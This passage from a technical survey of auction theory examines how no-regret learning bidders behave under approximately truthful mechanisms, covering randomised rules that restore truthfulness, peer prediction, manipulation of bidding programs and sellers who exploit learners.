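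A bidder therefore has an average regret below 2ε even if they report at random. With ε = 0.02, this is less than 0.04, while the regret bound for multiplicative weights with 100 possible reports is about 0.043 after 10,000 rounds. Over a run of that length, a bidder who ignores their own value meets the no-regret bound just as an honest bidder does. But the mechanism's performance guarantee assumes honest reports, and if the reports are random, the mechanism optimises for preferences that the bidders don't have.

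Nissim and colleagues also note that a lie can dominate the truth in such mechanisms and may leave the seller worse off. The software auction described earlier, which favours prices with a high reported revenue, provides a simple example. Suppose the possible prices are 0.5 and 1, and every buyer has a value of 1. A buyer who reports 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the reported revenue at a price of 1 and leaves it unchanged at 0.5. This makes the lower price more likely, whatever the others report. Making reports binding, as Pai and Roth suggest, deters buyers from exaggerating their values but not from this lie, since a buyer who reports 0.5 can still buy at 0.5.

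With 1,000 buyers and ε = 0.1, lying never gains a buyer more than about 0.006 per round. If all buyers are truthful, the price is almost always 1 and revenue is about 1,000 per round. Lying then gains practically nothing, because the revenue gap between the two prices is too large for one report to matter. If learners instead start by choosing between the two reports at random, about 500 of them report 1, both prices are equally likely, and lying gains the full 0.006. At a learning rate of 0.001, after 100,000 rounds the price is 1 in only about one round in twenty, and revenue is about 500. Around 44% of reports are still truthful by then, and learning has slowed because the price is already almost always 0.5.

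### Large markets need varied bids

Strategy-proofness in the large has a different weakness, because it assumes that other participants' reports are drawn independently from a distribution in which every report is possible. Learners' bids may stop meeting these conditions. They can become correlated because learners respond to the same past rounds, and they become less varied over time because learners abandon bids that have done badly.

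Two further examples from Azevedo and Budish, again for a uniform-price auction with two units per bidder, show which kind of variation in rivals' bids matters. Suppose first that every rival wants two units and bids either $100 or $200 for each, with equal probability. Demand at $100 exactly equals supply, so a bidder who asks for one unit instead of two will probably push the price from $100 to zero. The variation in rivals' bids doesn't affect whether demand covers supply.

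Now suppose each rival wants four units and bids either $100 or $25. About half of them bid $100, so demand at that price is close to supply but varies at random. The price is $100 or $25 with roughly equal probability, and in a large market a single bidder almost never affects which.

Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues (2015), in *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games*, describe an equilibrium in which this variety is missing at every market size. A seller offers k units to k bidders, and everyone pays the highest losing bid. Each bidder draws two values between 2 and 3, the larger for a first unit and the smaller for a second. If everyone bids truthfully, the price is about 2.5. If everyone instead bids truthfully for the first unit and 0 for the second, each bidder gets one unit for free. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to outbid someone else's first-unit bid, which is at least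 2. That losing bid would then set the price of both units, so the bidder would pay at least 4 for an extra value of at most 3.

Against these bids, a truthful second bid loses at least 1 per round, whether there are ten bidders or a million. No theorem shows that learners will reach this equilibrium from random starting bids, but once they did, they would have no reason to change their bids. If even 1% of the bidders made truthful second bids, a large market would have more serious bids than units, the price would rise to just over 2, and a single bidder could hardly change it.

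Random absences can supply the missing variety in bids. If each bidder is absent with a small probability, units are sometimes left over after everyone present has received one. A bidder can then win a spare unit with a small positive second bid, so bids of 0 no longer persist. Drawing new values every round can also keep the bids varied, as in the theorem by Feng and colleagues.

### When welfare survives

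The rebate auction stays almost efficient because an inefficient outcome is costly to the high bidder, while a low price costs neither bidder anything. Let the values be v > w, let any rebate lie between 0 and ε, and suppose nobody bids above their value. Without rebates, the high bidder's regret limits how many rounds they can lose, as shown earlier. Always bidding truthfully now gives up at most ε per round in rebates, so the limit on the share of lost rounds becomes

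(R(T)/T + ε)/(v − w).

If the two are the only bidders, each of these rounds reduces welfare by at most v − w, so the average welfare loss is at most R(T)/T + ε. With ε = 0.01, the high bidder loses at most 2% of rounds in the long run, and far fewer at the equilibrium above. There is no similar bound on lost revenue.

Welfare guarantees based on smoothness are similarly robust, since they do not require anyone to be truthful. Suppose a seller adds a rebate of at most ε per bidder to a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism with μ at most 1. The rebates can raise the payoffs of n bidders by at most nε in total, so that is the most they can hide in the calculation. Average welfare is still at least

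λ·OPT − n·(ε + R(T)/T).

For a first-price auction with two bidders, a highest value of 1 and rebates of up to 0.01, the long-run guarantee falls only from 63% to 61%.

In large markets, smoothness can guarantee full efficiency without truthful bids. In the auction for k units, the equilibrium with second bids of 0 achieves about 97% of the maximum welfare. Feldman and colleagues prove that if bidders are absent at random, the worst equilibrium approaches 100% as the number of bidders n grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n. This holds for simultaneous auctions of several types of goods, even if some are complements. The bids are too simple to express such preferences, so the result cannot depend on truthful reporting. Roughgarden and colleagues count this as an advantage of smoothness arguments, which also extend to no-regret play. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability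 of Equilibria* (2023) shows that when smoothness guarantees full efficiency in a large game, some no-regret rules also bring the players close to a Nash equilibrium, with an error that vanishes as the number of players grows.

A differentially private mechanism that uses reports to make a shared decision, such as where to build a school, has no comparable protection. Each person loses less than 2ε by misreporting, but if many people misreport, the school can end up in the wrong place and everyone can lose much more.

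### The lack of direct tests

Few studies have put no-regret learners into an approximately truthful mechanism and recorded what they report. Most work on such mechanisms calculates their performance as if everyone told the truth. For example, *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* introduces RegretFormer, which lets the user set a "regret budget", a limit on bidders' gain from lying, as a share of revenue. The paper then compares auctions by the revenue they would earn from truthful bidders. In the rebate auction, the same calculation would give revenue of 0.495 after rebates for ε = 0.01, while no-regret bidders would eventually leave the seller with a small loss.

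Newer mechanisms in which the seller learns have the same gap. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that repeatedly buys a service, such as backup electricity, without knowing how valuable each producer will be in different conditions. The platform tries the producers, updates its estimates and favours those with the highest estimated value minus asking price. It sets payments using only data from an initial phase in which bids had no influence. The mechanism is only approximately truthful because a producer's bid still affects how often the platform tries it later. Under a condition that rules out near-ties, a producer's average gain from lying over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/4) per round. The welfare guarantee assumes that producers bid truthfully.

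Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that bound is about 0.03 for a million rounds, roughly thirty times the gain of 0.001 at which a learner with the usual rate begins to respond. The theorem therefore does not rule out a gain large enough for learners to find if they could change their bids. Producers in this model cannot learn during the run, because they submit one bid at the start and keep it. The true gain may also be smaller than the bound.

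In *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, Leon and Etesami (2025) also let the seller learn. Their mechanism becomes approximately truthful and efficient in a market with changing conditions, but they do not model the bidders as no-regret learners.

The closest study of learners, *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022), concerns a different kind of mechanism, one that elicits information from people. It studies whether learning agents converge to truthful reports. It counts the outcome as truthful if both agents end up honest or if both always report the opposite of what they observed, since the two patterns can be impossible to tell apart without further information. It also notes that learners often keep exploring, so a designer cannot expect truthful reports in every round.

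Braverman (2021), in *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money*, works in the opposite direction, using low regret to show that truthful reports are nearly optimal. Participants report their preferences once, and learning algorithms then spend a fixed budget of tokens on their behalf to influence a joint decision. If a participant's algorithm ends with an average regret of at most ε after a truthful report, no other report would have gained the participant more than 2ε among the options available. The participants themselves do not learn what to report.

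*Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) uses a learning algorithm to estimate how much an advertiser could gain from misreporting. The algorithm tries different bids without access to the auction's rules. This gives an estimate of ε for an existing auction, but it does not show how far bids would move if every advertiser's software responded to that gain at once.

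## Can a small change in the rules bring learners to the truth?

A seller can bring learners close to truthful bidding by occasionally using a rule under which any untruthful bid lowers the bidder's payoff. The seller needs this rule in only a small share of rounds, so it doesn't have to be a good way to sell the item. Bidders choose their bids before they know which rule will apply, so they benefit from lying only if they gain more in the ordinary rounds than they lose in the others.

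### A random posted price

The simplest rule of this kind is the random price from the previous section, which ignores the other bidders. The seller draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, and the bidder buys at that price if their bid is at least as high. Bidding too high costs as much as bidding too low by the same amount. With a value of 0.8, for example, a bid of 1 leads the bidder to buy at prices between 0.8 and 1, which come up a fifth of the time and lose 0.1 on average, so the lie costs 0.02. In general, a truthful bidder earns v²/2 and a bidder who bids b earns vb − b²/2, so the cost of a lie is exactly

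v²/2 − (vb − b²/2) = (v − b)²/2.

Now suppose a bidder faces this random price with probability λ and an ε-truthful mechanism the rest of the time. Compared with always telling the truth, the bidder loses λ/2 times the average squared misreport and gains at most (1 − λ)ε. The difference cannot exceed average regret, so

average of (v − b)² ≤ 2((1 − λ)ε + R(T)/T)/λ.

With ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 0.018 in the long run. The typical misreport, meaning the square root of the average squared misreport, is then at most about 0.13. The table gives this bound for other values of λ, and for a bidder who has used multiplicative weights with 100 possible bids for a million rounds.

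| λ | Limit in the long run | Limit after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The long-run limit is nearly exact in the worst case. Suppose the ε-truthful mechanism is a second-price auction that pays a bonus of 0.001 to anyone who bids exactly 0.37. With λ = 0.1, a losing bidder with value 0.5 gains 0.0009 per round by bidding 0.37 and loses about 0.00085 because of the random price.

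### The rebate auction again

A random price does much better when the gain from lying grows gradually with the size of the lie. In the rebate auction described earlier, the seller pays each bidder 0.01 times (1 − bid), and the bidders' values are 1 and 0.5. In the two-bid version, no-regret learning eventually lowered the average price from 0.5 to about 0.009.

Now suppose the bidders can make any whole-cent bid up to their value, and the seller uses a random price in 20% of rounds. Because there is only one item, the seller offers it to one randomly chosen bidder in those rounds, so each bidder faces a random price in 10% of all rounds. Bidding x below value then gains 0.008x in rebates and costs 0.05x², so the best reduction is 0.08. A bid of 0.92 beats every bid the low bidder can make and earns the high bidder more than any other bid. The low bidder therefore always loses the auction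 rounds and does best by bidding 0.42.

Any two no-regret bidders must end up making these bids in nearly all rounds. The price in the auction rounds is 0.42, and the seller's average revenue after rebates is about 0.38, instead of a small loss.

But the random offers mean that some items go to the wrong bidder or to nobody. When the seller makes the random offer to the low bidder, that bidder buys 42% of the time, and otherwise the item goes unsold. Average welfare falls from nearly 1 to about 0.91. In general, the loss from the random rounds is at most their share of all rounds times the highest value.

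### Making any truthful auction strict

When the original auction is exactly truthful, much less randomness is enough. Aggarwal and colleagues start from the earlier result that mean-based learners become truthful in every strictly truthful auction. This holds for any learning rates, unlike in deterministic auctions, where all losing bids earn zero.

Suppose a seller takes any truthful auction and, with probability q, replaces it with a strictly truthful auction that has margin γ. A bidder never gains by lying in the original auction and loses at least γ by lying in the replacement, so the mixture is strictly truthful with margin qγ. By the earlier argument, mean-based learners with a threshold of δT then become truthful after δT/(qγ) rounds, which is less than T as long as q exceeds δ/γ. Aggarwal and colleagues set q to 2δ/γ. Since δ shrinks to zero as T grows, so does q, and the mixture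 becomes almost identical to the original auction.

Slightly randomising the revenue-maximising auction recovers the revenue the seller loses when bidders are learners. In the earlier example with uniform values and a reserve of 0.5, revenue was 0.42 with truthful bidders and 0.38 with learners. With slight randomisation, revenue from learners approaches 0.42 as T grows. Randomised auctions can therefore earn strictly more from learners than a second-price auction with any reserve, although Myerson's theorem rules this out for rational bidders.

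### How much revenue the seller loses on the way

Aggarwal and colleagues compare the seller's total revenue over a finite number of rounds with what truthful bidders would have paid in a second-price auction. They assume there are two bidders with fixed values that the seller knows nothing about.

If the seller has to keep the same rule throughout, the shortfall is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For multiplicative weights, δ is of order 1/√T, so bidders need about √T/q rounds to become truthful, and the seller may lose revenue in all of them. Afterwards, the seller still loses revenue in the share q of rounds that use the other auction. The total is about

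√T/q + qT,

which is smallest when q = T^(−1/4). With a million rounds, q is about 0.03 and the shortfall is about 63,000, or 6% of the number of rounds, if we ignore constants.

No truthful auction can improve on this order, even if the high bidder is truthful from the start. To learn, the low bidder must have some chance of winning when both bid truthfully. If this chance is q, the truthful bid earns at most about q more per round than the next lower bid, so learning takes at least √T/q rounds. But giving the low bidder that chance reduces revenue in every later round.

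A seller who can change the rule once can avoid this trade-off by running only a strictly truthful auction for about √T/γ rounds and then switching to an ordinary second-price auction. Bidders stay truthful after the switch because the truthful bid never does worse than another in a second-price auction, so it keeps its lead in total payoff. The shortfall is then of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. The seller must fix the time of the switch in advance, since bidders might otherwise gain by bidding to influence it.

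No schedule of truthful auctions can do better than √T, even if the seller knows the values. In any such auction, bidding truthfully gains at most one grid step per round over the next lower bid. With a learning rate of 1/√T, multiplicative weights therefore takes on the order of √T rounds to clearly favour the truthful bid. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that mixing exploration with exploitation works best in most learning problems, but here it is better to separate them.

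### The effect of small lies

The constants in these rates can be large. For the first phase, Aggarwal and colleagues propose a "staircase auction", which picks one of the two bidders at random and gives them the item with probability equal to their bid. With the payments that make it truthful, this is equivalent to the random posted price. If bids are in whole cents, a bidder who lies by one cent loses only 0.000025 per round, so bidders take a long time to learn to be exactly truthful. With Δ grid steps, the bound on the shortfall over T rounds is of order Δ²√T. For whole-cent bids, this exceeds T until T reaches about 100 million.

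The price recovers sooner than this bound suggests, because the seller earns nearly as much from a bid of 0.48 as from a bid of 0.50. Suppose two bidders with values 1 and 0.5 use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.001, and the seller runs the staircase auction for the first 100,000 of a million rounds. At the end of that phase, the weight on a bid x below the bidder's value, relative to the weight on the truthful bid, is exp(−25x²), which is 0.78 for x = 0.1 and 0.02 for x = 0.4. The low bidder then bids about 0.39 on average, so the average price is about 0.39 when the seller switches to a second-price auction, compared with about 0.27 without the first phase.

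### Holding participants to their reports

In 2010, Nissim and colleagues used a similar mixture to make differentially private mechanisms truthful. They were answering the objection that every report in such a mechanism is nearly optimal, even a false one. In their example, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes. Each candidate ranks the programmes and joins their favourite of the two on offer. If the government chose the most popular pair, a candidate who prefers A to B and B to C might rank B last to help A get chosen.

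The solution is to choose a pair of programmes completely at random with a small probability q, and otherwise by a differentially private rule. When the pair is random, the government assigns each candidate to whichever of the two they ranked higher. If that pair is B and C, the candidate who ranked B last ends up in C. Nissim and colleagues call this "imposition", because the mechanism restricts what participants can do after the choice.

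Let p be the probability of the least likely option in the random case, and suppose every lie costs at least g under some option. A lie then costs at least pg whenever the mechanism chooses at random, and it gains less than 2ε otherwise. If

q·p·g ≥ 2ε,

the mixture is strictly truthful, provided that each participant's preferences depend only on their own information. With three equally likely pairs and payoffs of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, both p and g are 1/3. For ε = 0.001, it is enough to choose at random in 1.8% of cases.

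A larger ε makes the private rule better at finding the best option, but requires more random choices. With the best balance between the two, the expected shortfall from the optimum is of order √(ln n/n) for n participants, or about 0.03 for 10,000. The mechanism needs no payments. It also works better than letting a randomly chosen participant decide, where each report matters only once in n times. Imposition holds everyone to their reports at once, so the loss from lying does not shrink as the group grows.

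The same method works in the software auction discussed earlier, where 1,000 buyers with value 1 learned to report 0.5 and halved the seller's revenue. Here the random price must fall between 0.5 and 1, because a buyer who reports 0.5 can still buy at 0.5 and loses nothing by missing a price of 1. Suppose the seller charges 0.75 in 3% of rounds and sells only to buyers who reported more. Reporting 0.5 then costs a buyer 0.0075 per round and gains at most about 0.006, so learners with the same learning rate of 0.001 move towards the truth. After 100,000 rounds, about 60% of reports are truthful. That is enough to raise the price to 1 in nearly all rounds without the 0.75 price, and revenue is about 600 per round instead of 500. After a million rounds, nearly all reports are truthful and revenue is about 990.

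### When the mechanism learns too

A seller who learns from past bids gives buyers another reason to lie. A buyer might bid low in early rounds, even if that means missing some purchases, to make the seller's algorithm set lower prices later. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) extends the method of Nissim and colleagues to this case.

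In each round, the designer uses multiplicative weights to choose from a set of mechanisms that are each truthful in a single round. With probability λ, the designer instead uses a "commitment mechanism", in which every lie costs at least β. Multiplicative weights already limits the influence of any one report, because a single past round changes the totals only slightly. If η is its learning rate and each agent takes part in at most m rounds, truthful reporting is an equilibrium as long as

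λβ ≥ 16ηm.

The proof works backwards from the last round, where a lie can't affect any later round and only risks the penalty. In the round before, a lie can slightly change the choice of mechanism in the last round, but the penalty outweighs any gain from this. The same argument applies to each earlier round.

The designer's total shortfall against the best single mechanism is of order √(mT). If each agent takes part in m = 100 of T = one million rounds, the shortfall is about 10,000, or 1% of the number of rounds, ignoring constants. The bound is useless if agents take part in every round and care equally about all of them. Huh and Kandasamy show that this is unavoidable when a seller posts prices to a single buyer of this kind, because any scheme that keeps truthful reporting optimal can lose at least a quarter of the item's maximum value per round.

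Unlike no-regret learners, these agents plan ahead. A learner's regret is calculated with the sequence of mechanisms held fixed, so the learner ignores its influence on later prices. The designer could use a smaller penalty against such learners, but the penalty would still have to be large compared with their average regret.

### Paying for information

The methods so far rely on participants caring about the outcome. Someone who reports too low a value misses a purchase they would have liked. But when a designer pays people for information, such as image labels, those people may care only about the payment. If the designer cannot check their answers, there may be no way to make every lie lower their payment.

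*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* studies this problem for two agents, Alice and Bob, who each see a noisy yes-or-no signal about every task. The standard Correlated Agreement mechanism pays an agent 1 for matching the other's report on the current task and subtracts 1 for matching the other's report on the previous task. Suppose both see "yes" in 40% of tasks, both see "no" in 40%, and their signals differ in the rest. If both report honestly, each matches the other's current report 80% of the time and the other's previous report 50% of the time, so each earns an average of 0.3 per task. An agent who always answers "yes" earns nothing on average. But if Bob's answers don't depend on his signals, Alice gains nothing by being honest.

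The paper proves that no mechanism of this type can make all no-regret agents truthful if its payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports. Agents can agree in advance on a sequence of answers that ignores their signals. For example, suppose Alice and Bob alternate together between "yes" and "no". Their answers always match on the current task and never match the previous report, so each earns the maximum of 1. Against Bob's sequence, Alice would earn about 0 by always being honest or by always giving the same answer. Both agents therefore have negative regret, like the scheduled bidding programs described earlier.

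Correlated Agreement does work for a narrower family of learners. Each learner chooses among four options: reporting honestly, reporting the opposite, always saying "yes" and always saying "no". It uses a fixed function to turn the options' total payoffs into probabilities. The function treats all four options alike, and the learner picks an option with probability close to 1 when that option's total payoff is far above the others'. Multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate is one example. The paper proves that, with probability 1, two such learners end up either both reporting honestly or both reporting the opposite.

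In the proof, an agent who always says "yes" gains 1 when the other says "yes" and loses it on the next task, so the total for this option stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and its opposite always sum to zero, so at any time at least one of them is in the lead or close to it. If Alice leans towards honesty and Bob towards the opposite, the totals for both choices fall and their leads shrink. Eventually, both agents lean the same way by chance, and from then on each agent's choice raises the total for the other's choice.

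The original 2022 version of the theorem lacked a necessary condition, which the authors added after Sergey Alexeev found the problem. The condition is that an agent's probability of choosing a trailing option must fall quickly enough as the lead grows. If it fell only in proportion to 1/lead, agents would report honestly more and more often but might never stop misreporting occasionally. The theorem covers only yes-or-no signals, and it is unknown whether any mechanism achieves the same result for signals with more possible values.

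### Paying learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

If the designer knows what each participant should do, small payments can be enough to get learners to do it. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) consider a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay the players. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare always earns 0.5, while hunting stag earns 1 if the other hunter joins in and 0 otherwise. The better equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, but learners who start out doubting that the other will do so can settle on hare.

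The mediator pays a player who takes the target action a small bonus α, plus 1 if another player has not taken their own target action. A hunter who chooses stag now earns 1 + α whatever the other hunter does. In general, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, each player's target action becomes better than every other action by at least α. A no-regret player must then take it in nearly all rounds, so the mediator rarely has to pay the extra 1.

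As in a single fixed auction, a larger bonus α means fewer deviations but a higher payment in every round. If average regret is of order 1/√T, the best choice of α makes both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4). The total payment still grows with T. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough in general, since learners can stay in a bad equilibrium with little regret until the money runs out.

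A seller must already know the bidders' values to use these payments to reward truthful bids. The random posted price doesn't require this knowledge, because bidders who bid untruthfully reduce their own expected profit. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers a principal who does not know the players' payoffs, and shows how the principal can learn them from no-regret players by combining payments with signals.

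## Can a user or a seller gain by manipulating the bidding programs?

So far, each program has used its bidder's true value. In practice, users enter their own values and may enter false ones. Kolumbus and Nisan model this as a second game between the users. Each user declares a value, and the programs then bid in T auctions as if the declarations were true. A user's payoff is their average profit per auction, calculated with their true value. The game is "manipulation-free" if honest declarations are a Nash equilibrium.

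A user may gain by making a false declaration to their own bidding program, because the rivals' programs are also learning and the declaration can change how they bid. The no-regret guarantee doesn't rule this out, since it means only that the program does nearly as well as the best fixed bid against the bids its rivals actually made.

Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two firms whose programs set their output. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each firm's true cost is 0.5 per unit. If both firms declare their true costs to their programs, each earns about 0.028. If one firm instead declares a cost of 0.375, its program produces more, the other program cuts back, and the first firm earns 0.031. But the other firm can do the same. In equilibrium both declare 0.4, and each earns only 0.02.

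### Declaring a value in a second-price auction

Suppose a user with value 0.4 faces a rival who declares 0.5, and both bidding programs use multiplicative weights. If the user truthfully declares 0.4, their program loses nearly every auction and earns nothing. If the user declares 1, the programs bid as in the earlier example with values 1 and 0.5. The user's program then wins nearly every auction at an average price of about 0.27, because the losing program stops learning before it settles on bidding its full value. The user therefore earns about 0.13 per auction.

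In simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan, the user profits by declaring a value far enough above 0.5, and profits more the higher the declaration, because the price falls towards 0.25 as the gap between the declared values grows.

This manipulation also makes the allocation inefficient, since a user with value 0.4 now beats one with value 0.5. The earlier result that the highest value wins nearly every round applies to declared values, which may differ from the true ones.

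The game in which users choose what values to declare has many equilibria. One user declares the highest possible value and wins, and the other declares any value that still leaves the winner a profit. Because the price is close to half the losing declaration, that declaration can be nearly twice the winner's true value. The loser earns nothing with any losing declaration, so they have no particular reason to be honest. Kolumbus and Nisan therefore cannot predict the seller's revenue.

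### Why the first-price auction rewards honesty

In a first-price auction, the programs compete until the price is close to the second-highest declared value. If the user with value 0.4 declares 1, their program wins at about 0.5 and the user loses 0.1 per auction. Declaring less than 0.4 doesn't help, because it can only make the program lose auctions it would have won at a profit. Declaring the true value is therefore a dominant strategy in the long run, to within a few steps of the bid grid.

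For two mean-based programs, this conclusion holds only if the time-average of play converges. Greedy online gradient ascent does not need that condition.

This reverses the usual ranking of the two auctions. In a second-price auction, winners normally cannot change the price they pay, but here a user's declaration affects how much the rival's program learns, and therefore the price. In a first-price auction, the program shades the bids for its user, but it needs the true value to determine when to stop bidding higher. The slightly randomised auctions described earlier lead programs to bid the declared values, which removes the reason to exaggerate in a second-price auction.

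### Two advertising slots

When winners pay their own bids, users do not always do best by telling their bidding programs their true values. Kolumbus and Nisan return to the generalized first-price auction with click rates of 1 and 0.5, in which the simulated bids climbed and collapsed. Two users each value a click at 1, so the clicks are worth 1.5 in total.

Let v be the higher declaration and w the lower. In simulations, the program with declaration v bids at most x with probability close to x/(w − x), for x up to w/2. The other program makes nearly the same bid with probability w/v and otherwise bids 0. Therefore, if v is very large, the program with the lower declaration gets the bottom slot almost for free, and its user earns 0.5. The other user gets the top slot at an average price of about 0.31w.

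In equilibrium, one user declares as high a value as possible and the other declares about 0.54. The top slot then costs 1/6 on average, which leaves the user who wins it a profit of 5/6.

| Outcome | Users' share of welfare | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the auction | 67% | 33% |
| Learning programs, honest declarations | 69% | 31% |
| Learning programs, equilibrium declarations | 89% | 11% |

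Each user would prefer to be the one who declares the high value, but if both declare the same value above about 3.3, both lose money. The 89% also depends on what the other user declares, even though, when v is very large, that user earns about 0.5 regardless. If they truthfully declared 1, the formulas would give the seller about 20% instead of 11%.

Kolumbus and Nisan have not proved that the programs bid this way, but their formulas closely match simulations with multiplicative weights. They report similar results for several other learning rules.

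### Payments between programs

Users could also let their programs pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies a game in which each user first sets what their program will pay the others after each combination of bids. The programs then learn to bid, counting these payments as part of their payoffs. An auction is stable if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else uses them.

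They prove that a second-price auction is never stable when the two highest values differ, whichever no-regret rules the programs use. They also construct an approximate equilibrium in which the seller's revenue falls to zero. For example, suppose the values are 1 and 0.5. The high-value user's program pays the rival 0.01 whenever it bids 1 and the rival bids 0. If it bids anything other than 1, it must pay the rival a very large sum. The program therefore learns always to bid 1, and the rival's program learns to bid 0 and collect the 0.01. The high-value user wins at a price of zero and keeps 0.99 per auction after paying the rival.

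In the earlier rebate auction, a small reward for low bids started a cycle because the high bidder also had a reason to bid less. Here the threat of the large payment prevents that cycle, so the price stays at zero.

First-price auctions are also unstable if the programs are mean-based. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse a policy in which the high-value user's program pays the rival η whenever the rival bids 0. The best η is half the rival's value, or 0.25 in this example. The rival's program still bids above 0 in a quarter of the auctions, so the high-value user's program cannot always win by bidding 0.

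| | Without payments | With η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| High-value user's profit | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Low-value user's profit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Welfare | 1 | 0.91 |

Welfare falls because the low-value user wins about 18% of the auctions. The loss is close to the maximum under this policy, about 9%. These figures come from the Nash equilibrium of the auction with payments. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that mean-based programs get the same average payoffs as in this equilibrium if their play converges, and simulations over 100,000 auctions gave similar results. With two users, every equilibrium of the payment game leaves both users better off than they would be without payments and gives the seller less revenue.

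Payments can also produce the low-price bidding that ordinary learning rules seem unlikely to reach. If both values are 1 and η is 1/e, each program's bids have the same distribution as in the worst coarse correlated equilibrium of Feldman and colleagues, where revenue was about 26% of the second-highest value.

Antitrust law restricts such payments between competing firms, but Kolumbus and colleagues argue that the rules for autonomous programs are much less clear. On blockchains, trading programs already pay to have their transactions carried out first.

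### A seller who changes the rules

A seller who can change the rules from round to round can also exploit learning programs. The seller first makes a bid very profitable and later overcharges for it. Mean-based learners rank bids by their total past payoff, so they keep making that bid until their losses have cancelled the early gains.

Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with a single buyer who draws a new value each round. The value is 0.25 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. A fixed price earns the seller at most 0.25 per round. Instead, the seller allows only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 never wins. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free in the first half of the rounds and has a price of 1 in the second half.

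| Buyer's value | Profit from bidding 1, first half | Profit from bidding 1, second half | When the buyer stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Never |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | After two thirds of the rounds |

The seller's average revenue is 1/3 per round. When the buyer's value is 0.5, the buyer makes no profit but also has no regret, because always bidding 0 would have earned nothing either.

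By allowing more bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each one, the seller can collect almost all of the buyer's average value, or nearly 0.5 per round in this example. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* extends the result to any number of buyers with the same distribution of values, but describes the auction as fairly impractical because it alternates ordinary second-price auctions with huge surcharges.

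Buyers who never bid above their value are harder to exploit. The seller's best strategy is then a first-price auction with a reserve that falls over time. In the example, the reserve could be 0.5 for the first third of the rounds and 0.25 afterwards. A buyer with a value of 1 could then save money by switching to 0.25, but bidding 0.5 earned so much more in the first third that the total profit from bidding 0.25 catches up only in the last round. Revenue is about 0.29 per round, still more than with any fixed price.

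### Learners that resist exploitation

Learners with no swap regret are harder to exploit because they judge each bid only by the rounds in which they used it. After switching to a new bid, they are not misled by how well it would have done under earlier rules. Hartline proves that, in games where payoffs are fixed and known, an opponent cannot earn more against such a learner in the long run than by committing to one strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the learner respond. But the opponent's advantage can take a long time to disappear.

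When values change every round, the buyer needs a stronger guarantee. In the example with free and expensive periods, the buyer would have done better at a value of 0.5 by bidding as they did at 0.25 and giving up after two thirds of the rounds. Braverman and colleagues design a learning rule that also has no regret about copying the bids it makes at lower values. The seller can then exceed Myerson revenue, the most any truthful auction could earn from rational bidders, only by an amount per round that goes to zero. This is because having no regret about acting as if one's value were lower is nearly the same as having no reason to report a lower value, so the buyer's average outcomes meet the same conditions as in a truthful auction.

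Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, showed that a bidding program can resist manipulation through reserve prices without relying on any form of swap regret. The program uses online gradient ascent to learn what share of the bidder's values to assign to each bid. For example, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% for bids of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 mean bidding 0 for the lowest half of values, 0.25 for the next 30% and 0.5 for the rest.

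In January 2026, Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, proved that any no-regret rule can be used in this way. The program gives the rule the gradient of the bidder's expected payoff with respect to the shares. If all bidders do this, the seller's expected total revenue is at most

Mye(D)·T + o(T),

where Mye(D) is the Myerson revenue per round for the distribution of values D, and o(T) is an amount that becomes negligible relative to T. The seller may change the auction every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. With multiplicative weights, the extra term is of order n√(T ln K) for n bidders and K possible bids. For two bidders, 100 bids and a million rounds, this is about 4,300, or 0.4% of the number of rounds, ignoring constants.

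To see why this works, suppose a buyer's values are uniform between 0 and 1, the price is 0.8, and earlier free rounds have led the buyer to buy whenever their value is above 0.4. The seller earns 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A truthful sale to the same values, at a fixed price of 0.4, would earn 0.24, so the seller's excess revenue is 0.24. The gradient is the buyer's profit at the lowest value at which they buy, 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Always bidding 0 would avoid buying at 60% of values, so the estimated gain from doing so is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which equals the seller's excess revenue. A no-regret rule keeps the total of these estimated gains small, which keeps the seller's excess revenue small.

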